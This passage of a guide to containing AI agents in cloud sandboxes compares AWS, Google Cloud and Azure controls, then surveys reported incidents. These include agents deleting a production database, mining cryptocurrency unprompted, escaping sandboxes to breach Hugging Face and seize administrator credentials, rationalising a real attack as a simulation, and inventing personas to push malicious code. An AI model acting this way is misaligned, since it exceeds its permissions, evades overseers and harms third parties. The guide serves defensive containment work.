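| Cost | Cleaning jobs, and charges for anything missed | No fee for the account, but more administration |
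| Certainty | Limited to what the cleaning tools can find | No resources from earlier runs |

A new account also starts with the default quotas, but the operator then has to request an increase for every run that needs a GPU machine.

AWS keeps a closed account for 90 days, during which the customer can reopen it, and then deletes what is left. It can still charge for Reservations and Savings Plans after closure. AWS also limits how many member accounts an organization can close in 30 days. For larger organizations, the limit is about a tenth of the total. The University of East London, which AWS quotes as a customer, manages more than 330 sandbox accounts. If those were its whole organization, it could close only about 33 every 30 days.

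Other platforms have the same problem. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use Salesforce's business software, found that fully resetting a test environment meant creating a new one, which was impractical for large-scale evaluation. It therefore resets only the settings that each task should have changed. This works for an agent that does roughly what the task requires, but it would miss anything else that a misbehaving agent changed.

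Reusing an account is reasonable for routine tasks with tight SCPs. The extra certainty of a new account is worth the trouble when the run tests whether an agent misbehaves. The operator should also retire any account in which an agent tried to get round its limits, because the agent may have hidden something where the tools don't search.

### How leftovers spoil later results

Leftover resources cost money and can make an evaluation's results wrong. They can cause the unwanted passes mentioned earlier, and AWS's documentation for aws-bench warns that leftover state can also cause random failures, according to InfoQ.

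An agent can pass without doing anything if its task is to build a working function and the previous agent's function is still there, because the program that checks the account will find that function. An agent can also fail because teardown missed one m5.xlarge machine. That machine uses four of the account's five vCPUs, so AWS refuses to start the new agent's two-vCPU machine.

Unwanted passes can add up over a series of runs. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in a clean account, and teardown misses a successful result with probability q. If a surviving result always makes the next run pass, the pass rate s settles where

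**s = p + (1 − p)qs, so s = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)**

If an agent really succeeds 30 percent of the time, missing one failure in five raises the measured rate to 35 percent, and missing half of the failures raises it to 46 percent.

In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) used fixed actions instead of a live model to test contamination between runs. The first run in each pair requested a change to a service, which usually took effect only after a delay. When both runs shared the service, the change altered the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, including every pair with a delay. It altered no second-run scores in the 200 pairs where the researchers waited for the change to finish, then restored and checked the service before starting the second run. Giving each run its own storage names worked equally well. The researchers deliberately added the delays, so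 the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they show why an operator should wait for unfinished requests before resetting anything.

The same delay can make the first run's score wrong. An evaluator who checks the account at 15:00 may record a failure for a database that becomes ready at 15:05. It is better to cut the agent's access at 15:00, wait for pending operations to finish, and score the result before deleting anything.

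In safety evaluations, what one agent leaves behind for the next may matter more than a wrong score. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left instructions and files, which agents in later runs found and used. A later agent may misbehave because of what it read, and an evaluator who treated the runs as independent would then count one agent's behavior several times.

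aws-bench needs a thorough reset because its official scenarios deploy 30 stacks across seven regions, according to Classmethod. AWS includes a command for resetting resources, and the official procedure also checks for drift, meaning differences between the resources and the templates that created them. Drift checks cover what the benchmark deployed, but not necessarily what an agent added.

*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain servers and other infrastructure, rebuilds the environment before every attempt instead of relying on the previous cleanup. An operator who reuses AWS accounts can list each account's resources just before a run and compare them with a known clean list. If the evaluator finds a leftover only after the run, they should repeat the run in a clean account or, as Casheekar and Tangirala suggest, count the runs it connects as one.

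## The same controls on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

On Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, an operator can empty a sandbox with one request, without a program like aws-nuke. Their permission systems also differ from AWS's, so an operator who moves the example agent to either cloud has to redesign some of the guardrails.

On Google Cloud, the natural sandbox is a project, which contains resources and identities and belongs to a folder in an organization. On Azure, the natural sandbox is a subscription, which contains resources organized into resource groups and belongs to a management group.

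| AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox account | Project | Subscription, or one resource group in it |
| Organizational unit | Folder | Management group |
| SCP | Deny policies and organization policies | Azure Policy; deny assignments in a few cases |
| RCP and data perimeter | Deny policies and VPC Service Controls | Network security perimeter, for some services |
| Region and machine-type limits | Organization policies | Azure Policy |
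| Permissions boundary | Principal access boundary, which limits resources and not actions | Conditions on who may assign which roles |
| Role for a machine or function | Service account | Managed identity |
| VPC Block Public Access | Firewall policy on the folder | Security admin rules |
| Budget action | Function that disables billing; spend caps for a few services | Budget that triggers automation; spending limit on some subscriptions |
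| aws-nuke or account closure | Project deletion | Resource group deletion |

### Deny policies and organization policies

An AWS SCP restricts the identities in an account wherever they send requests, whereas a Google Cloud deny policy restricts access to the resources under the organization, folder or project it is attached to. According to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, a deny policy overrides any role and can apply to every user on the internet. One policy can therefore block both the agent and an outsider, which takes an SCP and an RCP on AWS. However, it doesn't restrict what the agent does in someone else's project.

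The operator can attach this rule to the sandbox folder, where the agent has no permissions:

```json
{
  "deniedPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/public:all"],
  "exceptionPrincipals": [
    "principalSet://goog/group/operators@example.com"
  ],
  "deniedPermissions": [
    "iam.googleapis.com/serviceAccountKeys.create",
    "cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects.delete"
  ]
}
```

It stops the agent from creating a long-term key for a service account (an identity for software) and from deleting the project along with the evidence in it.

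Deny policies can block only some permissions, and their conditions can test only a resource's tags. So an operator can't write one that applies only to other regions, large machines or requests after 15:00. Organization policies, which limit how people may configure resources, can restrict the regions and machine types. To enforce the deadline, a program has to attach a deny policy or stop the project at 15:00.

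### Principal access boundaries

A principal access boundary limits which projects, folders or organizations an identity can reach. Once the operator binds it to the sandbox project, it covers every service account there, including those the agent creates later, so the operator doesn't need the induction argument that an AWS permissions boundary requires.

Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* gives the rule for combining several of them. Let V be the set of permissions that the policies can block, and R₁ to Rₙ the resources that each policy lists. Even if a role grants permission p on resource r and no deny policy blocks it, the request succeeds only if

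**p ∉ V or r ∈ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ**

Because the lists form a union, each extra policy can widen the agent's reach, whereas an extra level of SCPs on AWS can only narrow it. If the operator binds a second policy to the sandbox folder so that one agent can read files in a shared project, every service account in the folder becomes eligible to access that project, although each still needs a role there. Removing the last policy makes every resource on Google Cloud eligible.

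The other weakness is that a policy can block only the permissions its version covers. In Google Cloud's example, a user named Lee is confined to one organization but can still take snapshots of data-processing jobs in others, because his policy can't block that permission. Google Cloud adds permissions in new versions, but existing policies stay on their old version until someone updates them. An operator can choose automatic updates, which Google Cloud advises against because users might suddenly lose access. That risk is acceptable in a sandbox.

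If Google Cloud can't evaluate a boundary, it denies the request. This happens most often with newly created identities, so an agent's requests from a new service account may fail for a short time. An evaluator should not count these failures as the agent's mistakes.

### VPC Service Controls

VPC Service Controls set a perimeter around one or more projects and block requests to selected Google services that cross it. If an agent tries to copy a Cloud Storage file to a bucket outside the perimeter, the perimeter can block the copy even though the agent has permission to read the file. The organization's administrators manage the perimeter, so controlling a project doesn't let an agent change the perimeter.

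One perimeter does what takes several policies on AWS, but it covers only services that the operator selects and Google supports. It also doesn't block ordinary internet traffic, so the project still needs a firewall. If the agent's container runs outside the perimeter, the operator has to allow its requests in, preferably from only one network address.

### Stopping a project by disabling billing

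On AWS, an emergency SCP leaves machines running. Disabling billing on a Google Cloud project, by contrast, shuts down all services in it, according to Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*. In Google's design, a budget sends notifications to a small function, which disconnects the project from its billing account once the cost exceeds the budget.

The sample code needs changes before an operator uses it with an agent. The Python version only simulates the stop until somebody changes a setting. The setup script also puts the function in the project it is supposed to stop, and makes the function's service account an administrator of the billing account. An agent with broad permissions in that project might take over the function and affect every other project on the same billing account. The function should run in an operator project and target the sandbox project. It can't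 disable billing while the sandbox project is locked to its billing account, so the operator should rehearse the stop.

The main weakness is the delay before the function runs. Costs usually appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours, according to Google documentation quoted in *Are there any APIs to get billing costs?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Suppose the agent's machines cost $55.47 an hour, as in the AWS example with one large GPU machine. With a $200 threshold, a 24-hour reporting delay and an immediate stop, the total could reach $1,531, compared with $1,587 in the AWS example, where the shut-off took another hour.

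Disabling billing can also destroy evidence. Google Cloud warns that some resources may be lost permanently and that machines with local solid-state disks can't restart. Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* describes a milder response, a function that shuts down virtual machines but leaves stored results intact.

Since July 2026, Google Cloud has also offered spend caps in preview. They use estimated costs, which arrive faster than billing reports, and pause new requests to a service when its spending exceeds the cap. Enforcement isn't instant, and customers still pay for any excess, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. In July, the caps covered only the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, according to *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026), an article by the Google reseller G-gen. A cap can therefore limit spending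 on model calls but not on virtual machines.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about how a spend cap's pause ends. According to the release notes, the pause lasts until someone lifts it, but Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that services resume automatically in the next budget period. The operator should assume that a function the agent left behind could start again on the first of the month.

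### Azure Policy, deny assignments and roles

Azure Policy can block requests to create or change a resource if its location, size or another setting is forbidden. A policy assigned to the management group applies even to the subscription's Owner, the role with full control. *Azure Authorization*, from the cloud architecture blog Journey of the Geek, recommends such a policy over resource locks for preventing deletion, because an Owner can remove a lock.

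Azure Policy is still much narrower than an SCP. The only action it can block directly is deletion, according to Native's *Azure Policy effects*. It can't stop an agent from starting a stopped machine or reading a storage account's access keys, so the operator has to leave those permissions out of the agent's role.

Azure deny assignments override every role, but customers can't create them directly, according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*. They can only request them through a deployment stack, a group of resources that Azure manages together from a template. This can protect the operator's log storage from deletion, but it can't limit what the agent builds elsewhere.

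A stack may also fail to keep stored data private. McWilliams (2025), in *Deny Assignment Not Blocking Access to Storage Account*, reports that a test user with a data-reading role could still open files in a storage account covered by a stack's deny settings. The agent also needs a role that can't change those settings. Microsoft's *Create and deploy Azure deployment stacks in Bicep* lists one but warns that Azure is still rolling out enforcement of the relevant permission region by region, so the operator should test whether it is enforced.

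The agent's role matters more on Azure because so few controls sit above it. An Owner can assign roles, and Journey of the Geek points out that anyone who can assign roles can normally give themselves any role in the same scope. The Contributor role is safer because it lets the agent build nearly anything but not assign roles or change policies. If the agent's machines need permissions of their own, the operator can let the agent assign a short list of roles, and only to certain kinds of identity.

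Those machines use managed identities, whose credentials Azure renews automatically. An agent that attaches an existing managed identity to its machine can use that identity's permissions, much as it could by passing a role on AWS. A preview feature limits which Azure services can use an identity, according to Entra Diff's *Assignment restriction for managed identities (preview)* (2026). Keeping every identity with valuable permissions out of the agent's subscription is simpler.

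### Azure's spending limit

Azure has a true spending limit, but only on subscriptions that come with credit. Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* explains that the limit always equals the credit, and that pay-as-you-go and commitment subscriptions can't have one. When charges use up the credit, Azure stops the virtual machines and makes stored data read-only.

A new Azure free account comes with a 200-dollar credit, which matches the example agent's budget. The credit lasts 30 days and is only meant for new customers, so an evaluator can't use it for a long series of runs. Microsoft also offers 150 dollars of credit a month with a Visual Studio subscription. If that credit runs out, Azure disables the Azure subscription only until the next credit arrives, so the operator should delete any leftover resources before then.

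The limit doesn't cover support plans or most third-party products in the Azure Marketplace, which are charged separately. The account's administrator can also remove the limit if there is a valid payment method, so the agent should have no billing role, and it is safer still to use an account without a stored card.

On a pay-as-you-go subscription, the operator has to rely on budgets, which can trigger automation. Microsoft's *Set an Azure spending budget for a customer*, an older guide for resellers, says spending data refreshes once a day. If that is still true, the possible overspend is about the same as on AWS.

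### Deleting the container

| | Google Cloud project | Azure resource group | Azure subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request removes | Everything in the project | Everything in the group | Access to all groups, followed by deletion |
| Recovery period | 30 days, less for some data | None for the group; some services keep deleted items | 30 to 90 days after cancellation |
| What can remain | The project ID, data copied elsewhere, some charges | Other groups, directory identities | Directory identities, data copied elsewhere |

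Deleting a Google Cloud project makes it unusable immediately, and the operator doesn't have to list its regions or resource types. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, the project's owners can restore it for 30 days, though Cloud Storage may delete files after seven. The project may also keep generating charges until the end of the billing cycle, so Google recommends disabling billing first. In *How to minimize accidental cloud cost on Google Cloud Platform*, van Holsteijn prefers to disable billing without deleting the project, because recovery then has no deadline. That suits a developer who may want the project back, but after a test of misbehavior the operator should save the evidence and then delete the project.

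Deleted Google Cloud projects count toward the customer's project quota during the 30 days before they are permanently removed. An evaluator who creates and deletes ten projects a day would have about 300 awaiting removal. A deleted project's ID can never be reused, so test scripts shouldn't depend on a fixed one.

Some services make a whole project harder to delete. According to Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*, projects with Oracle databases have a lien, a marker that protects them from deletion. The databases also keep costing money during the recovery period unless the operator deletes them first.

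On Azure, deleting one resource group is enough to clean up after an agent only if the agent worked in that group alone. An agent with a role over the whole subscription can create more groups. Some services also create a second group for their own resources, and Azure protects it with a deny assignment. A volunteer moderator explains in *cant delete this deny assignments* (2026) that the operator has to delete the service to remove that group.

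Azure keeps identities in a directory, Microsoft Entra, which can serve many subscriptions. If the agent registered an application there, its identity and password can outlast the resource group and even the subscription. Deleting a managed identity leaves references to it on the resources that used it, as Entra Diff (2025) notes. Deleted key vaults, which store passwords and keys, stay recoverable for 7 to 90 days. Their names stay reserved during that time, so a later run that needs the same name may fail.

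### The six-hour agent on each cloud

On Google Cloud, the operator gives the agent a new project in the sandbox folder, with one permitted region, a principal access boundary and a service perimeter. At 15:00 the harness stops, and a program attaches a deny policy. The evaluator scores the result and copies out the logs, and the operator then disables billing and deletes the project. Deleting the project removes everything in it, including the hourly function that the agent created at 11:10. If the stop is immediate, the operator could run the large GPU machine for 3 hours and 36 minutes before using up 200 dollars, an hour longer than on AWS.

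On Azure, the agent gets the Contributor role on one resource group in a separate subscription. At 15:00 the operator removes that role and the roles of the agent's managed identities, scores the result and deletes the group.

| Harm | Google Cloud compared with AWS | Azure compared with AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Slightly better, because the stop is faster | Better on credit subscriptions, otherwise similar |
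| Survival after the run | Better | Better for resources, worse for directory identities |
| Reach into other accounts | Similar | Worse if subscriptions share a directory |
| Harm to third parties | Better once someone notices | Similar |
| Loss or leakage of data | Better against leaks, worse for evidence after a forced stop | Worse, because deny rules cover less |

Azure's most serious disadvantage is the shared directory. A Global Administrator can take control of every subscription in the directory, so an agent that obtained such an identity could reach the operator's production systems. A separate directory for the sandbox removes this path but requires more administration. Operators who keep one directory can at least watch for such a takeover in its audit logs, which began to include these events, in preview, in January 2025, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation*.

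Both providers may also step in if an agent attacks somebody. Google shuts down the workloads of projects it suspends for breaking its terms, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. On Azure, Karpuragaurai (2026), in *System-protected tenant root deny assignment “[UnusualActivity] Full Deny” blocking Trusted Signing*, describes a deny assignment that blocked all of one user's actions. The user had an Owner role but couldn't remove it. If Microsoft blocked the operator's only administrator this way, nobody could delete the agent's machines, so the operator needs a second administrator whose identity the test never uses.

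## What AI agents have done with live access

Since 2025, companies, researchers and a government institute have published reports of AI agents that misbehaved on real systems. None of these agents worked in an account with all the guardrails described so far. Most of the reports also describe failures, because an operator whose policies block a bad request has little reason to publicize it. The reports therefore can't show how often a capable agent would get past the limits of a well-guarded account. They are better evidence of what agents try, how fast they work and how much damage a missing control can allow.

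| Case | Access | Main guardrail missing |
|---|---|---|
| **With cloud credentials** | | |
| PocketOS database, 2026 | A token that also worked on production | A token limited to the test environment |
| AWS outage linked to Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's broad permissions | Narrower permissions and a second person's approval |
| Intrusion that Sysdig reported, November 2025 | A leaked long-term key | A cap on the role of an existing function |
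| AWS decoy server, 2026 | Fake credentials | None, as AWS left the decoy open on purpose |
| **With network access only** | | |
| Alibaba's ROME, 2025 | Training servers | Outbound traffic blocked by default |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | Sandboxes that could reach a shared internal server | Isolation from that server |
| Anthropic's test agents, 2026 | A test environment connected to the internet by mistake | A connection test before the run |
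| UK test agents, July 2026 | The open internet | A list of permitted destinations |
| Artex campaigns, 2026 | The open internet | Protection of the victims' keys |

The cases with cloud credentials provide the most useful evidence about policies such as SCPs, because those agents sent requests to a provider's control plane. The other cases are mainly evidence about containers, networks and monitoring, although OpenAI's agents, which started without cloud credentials, later obtained some.

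### Deletions by mistake

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it used a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume. This one request removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

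Railway later recovered the data. At the time, users could undo a deletion made in Railway's web dashboard within 48 hours, but a deletion made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

When Crane questioned the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action regardless of the real cause. But the token clearly worked on production. An alarm would not have saved the database, since even the ten-second event rule in the earlier cost comparison would have fired after the deletion. The example agent's account contains no production data, so a similar mistake there could destroy only the results of the run and anything else the operator had left accessible to the agent.

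In December 2025, a 13-hour AWS outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production. Both explanations can be true, because an agent that works with a person's permissions can do anything the person can. Under either explanation, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

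### Administrator rights in eight minutes

An attack on a real AWS account began on November 28, 2025, when an intruder found working keys in a public storage bucket. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the attack for the security company Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. A person directed the attack, apparently using a language model to write code and help with decisions.

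The keys belonged to an IAM user who was not an administrator but could read data from many services and change Lambda functions. One existing function, the over-privileged one mentioned earlier, had an administrator role. The intruder took control of it and had administrator rights eight minutes after stealing the keys. A permissions boundary on the function's role could have prevented the escalation.

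The intruder went on to use 19 principals, by Brucato and Clark's count: five users and 14 sessions of six roles. Four of the users already existed, and the intruder created the fifth and made it an administrator. Blocking one of these principals would have left 18 others, while an SCP on the account would have restricted all of them at once.

The account belonged to an organization, and the intruder tried to get into its other accounts. The attempt on the management account failed because the role the intruder asked for doesn't exist there, so the failure doesn't show how strong or weak any guardrail was. The intruder also tried account numbers outside the organization, including two that were just digits in ascending or descending order. Brucato and Clark take these as signs of a language model inventing details.

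The intruder also called nine AI models through Bedrock and then tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, the large GPU machine from the spending examples, but AWS had none available. The intruder then started a p4d.24xlarge, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. The five minutes cost about $2.73, but a month would have cost about $23,600. The machine has 96 vCPUs, so somebody must have raised the account's quota for such machines from the default of zero to at least 96. With the default quota, or with the SCP on machine types that Sysdig recommends, AWS would have refused all of these launches.

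The evidence that the intruder used AI is good but circumstantial. It includes thoroughly commented code written very quickly, a session with "claude" in its name, and a script that refers to a nonexistent code repository. The evidence doesn't show how many of the decisions a person made.

Speed alone would not be enough to identify an agent. The Hacker News' *Compromised IAM Credentials Power a Large AWS Crypto Mining Campaign* (2025) describes an apparently conventional campaign that Amazon detected the same month. The attackers had stolen credentials with administrator-like permissions, and their mining programs were running within ten minutes of the first access. They created more than 50 container clusters in some accounts and set up groups that could grow to 999 machines. They also turned on deletion protection for their machines, which can block an automatic shut-off. An operator should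 expect to have only minutes to react, whether an agent or a person with a script is using the account.

### An agent on a decoy server

AWS has measured an agent's pace more directly with MadPot, its network of decoy servers. One decoy imitated an MCP server, which offers tools to AI agents. One of its tools supplied fake cloud credentials. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), an agent tested the credentials within ten seconds of finding the tool. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It listed storage buckets, IAM users and content-delivery settings, and took steps to keep its access.

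Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) adds that the agent tried five ways to remove the decoy's data, switching when one failed. About a quarter of its actions came less than half a second after the previous one. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

It isn't clear who launched the agent. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that it was acting autonomously. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. An ordinary script could have matched the agent's speed but could not have used tools its author had never seen.

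Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes is about 7.4 a minute. With CloudTrail's usual five-minute delay, an agent at this pace would take about 37 actions before the operator's software could read the record of the first. Over six hours, it would take nearly 2,700. AWS built the decoy to attract attackers, so the case shows how quickly an agent can explore a permissive environment, but not how far it would get against restrictive policies.

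### Stolen keys that paid for more agents

The Artex campaigns are clearer cases of people using agents for crime. Artex is an open-source program in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner authorizes to find its weaknesses. Criminals used it to attack systems without the owners' authorization. AWS says that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, MadPot captured requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' working records of their campaigns.

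Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the largest campaign stole keys for AI services from applications exposed on the internet. The agents checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool, which they used for the model calls in further thefts. People directed the agents by giving them a sequence of countries to work through, telling them to prefer companies to personal projects, and ruling out targets in mainland China. Amazon linked the activity to Chinese threat groups with moderate confidence.

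The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily breach all of them. The account also relies on the agents' own descriptions, which could be wrong. Even so, the method of payment matters for containment. An operator normally expects an agent to stop when the harness stops calling the model. But if the agent has found somebody else's key and left a program running that can use it, that program could keep calling a model at the key owner's expense, and the calls would not appear on the operator's bill.

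In some intrusions described in an FBI alert about Artex, attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. That is slower than the Sysdig case, but the figures are hard to compare because the Sysdig timing started when the intruder already had a working key.

In a related set of attacks, people did use agents with valid AWS credentials. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes research by the security company Arctic Wolf on AntiFox, a program derived from Artex. Attackers who had obtained AWS credentials elsewhere used AntiFox to search accounts for permissions, databases and storage. Amazon replied that AWS services "were not compromised and operated as designed" and advised customers to grant as few permissions as possible. AWS had enforced the permissions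 its customers set, but those permissions were too broad once attackers had the credentials.

### Unrequested mining at Alibaba

Alibaba's agent mined cryptocurrency without being asked to, whereas people had asked for the Artex attacks. Alibaba was training a model called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens behavior that scores well. ROME could use tools and run code on Alibaba's cloud servers.

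*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes how the team discovered the problem. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems, along with traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in their outbound traffic rules, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

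In one episode, an agent opened a remote-access connection from a cloud machine to an address outside the company. It also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. Its tasks neither requested nor required these actions. The tool calls in the agent's logs are strong evidence that it caused the traffic. The researchers' explanation, that the behavior was a side effect of reinforcement learning, is plausible but harder to establish from logs.

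The agent didn't need cloud credentials for any of this, because the machines were already running. An SCP on machine types or a vCPU quota wouldn't have stopped it, since it requested no new machines. A budget alarm would have been nearly as useless, because a GPU machine costs the same per hour whether it trains a model or mines cryptocurrency. The firewall detected the traffic, but the agent still established and used its outside connection. Blocking all network destinations except a short list could have stopped both the connection and the mining traffic.

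### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had told them to complete ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, but had not told them to attack anyone outside it. The agents worked in sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud.

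The isolation had already failed in smaller ways. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were using an internal software server to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised the server and caused an outage. They then used a previously unknown flaw in it to get out of their sandboxes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

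Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the agents obtained credentials, moved through cloud systems and reached the benchmark's solutions. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over roughly two and a half days. That averages about one action every 12 seconds across many agents, though the pace would have varied.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. In a separate test the same day, another model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. This is the most worrying detail for an operator who gives an agent no cloud credentials, because the agents' starting permissions did not limit them when other credentials were within reach.

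Several controls could have interrupted this sequence. The agents should not have shared a server they could write to, and administrator credentials should not have been reachable from the test network. Somebody could also have stopped the tests after the outage in early July. Patching could not have closed the software flaw, because it was unknown at the time.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to review only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Their review is therefore better evidence about the attack than about how often agents had crossed smaller boundaries in the months before. METR had also noted gaps in the material it received, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts in mid-August.

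### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs for similar cases. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorized access to a real organization. The testing firm Irregular supplied the environment. OpenAI later said that a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment had also given OpenAI's models internet access.

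The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, so real systems at first looked like part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that they were not:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it had reached real production systems and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all.
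- An internal research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. This rate doesn't measure how likely an agent is to attack when it can, because an agent in a properly sealed environment can't reach a real target. The newest model's better behavior is encouraging, but it is a single case. The connection test recommended earlier would have found the mistake without relying on any model's judgment.

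### The UK's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone.

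In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By these figures, the rate for Mythos 5 was 21 percent of runs, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and in this evaluation, mentioned earlier, agents used what another agent had left on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behavior would be in other conditions.

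In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and edited its earlier posts when somebody challenged them. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

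AISI's security team noticed unusual outbound traffic on the morning of July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behavior had begun three days earlier, on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system watching the evaluation. AISI has since started to build such a system and to restrict which addresses its agents can reach.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems. This is only modest evidence that the sandbox held, because agents with open internet access had little need to break out. The same agents might behave differently in a container that can reach only AWS and a package mirror.

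The difficulty of the task seems to have mattered. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Eric Brandwine, an AWS vice president quoted by Computertrends, says that agents used for defense also start trying absurd things when they get an impossible task, such as breaking out of sandboxes and looking for more keys. Guardrails that accidentally make a task impossible may therefore encourage the agent to test them. Running a known correct solution beforehand, as suggested earlier for fair scoring, also reduces this risk.

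### Measured abilities

Tests can measure how reliably agents do what they did in incidents when an opportunity arose. The most relevant tests concern replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published the main set, *RepliBench*, in 2025. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running.

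RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50 percent in 15 families, and in 9 when only the hardest tasks counted. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

**pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

The score counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model can score 50 percent with a success rate of only 6.7 percent per attempt. This is a sensible measure for containment, because an agent that can retry needs only one success, but it would exaggerate how reliably the model performs a task. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible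 threat of replication.

Later models did better on replication tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts the success rate at about 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings and measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted. They predate the models involved in the July 2026 incidents, so the current rate is probably higher.

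The example agent would have trouble with the second part of replication, because the harness calls the model from outside the container and the weights aren't stored in the AWS account. Its ability to obtain machines and keep programs running is more relevant. The agent's role already lets it start a machine, so it doesn't have to rent one elsewhere.

*AWS Security Digest #260* summarizes an experiment that tested agents on cloud permissions. The agents received a leaked AWS access key and reached stored data in about a minute, using credentials for another account that they found in a storage bucket. This is a second-hand account, and the test environment contained a usable path, so the result shows that an agent can find a weakness quickly, not that every account has one. A sandbox account with no stored credentials and no trusted links would not have offered this path.

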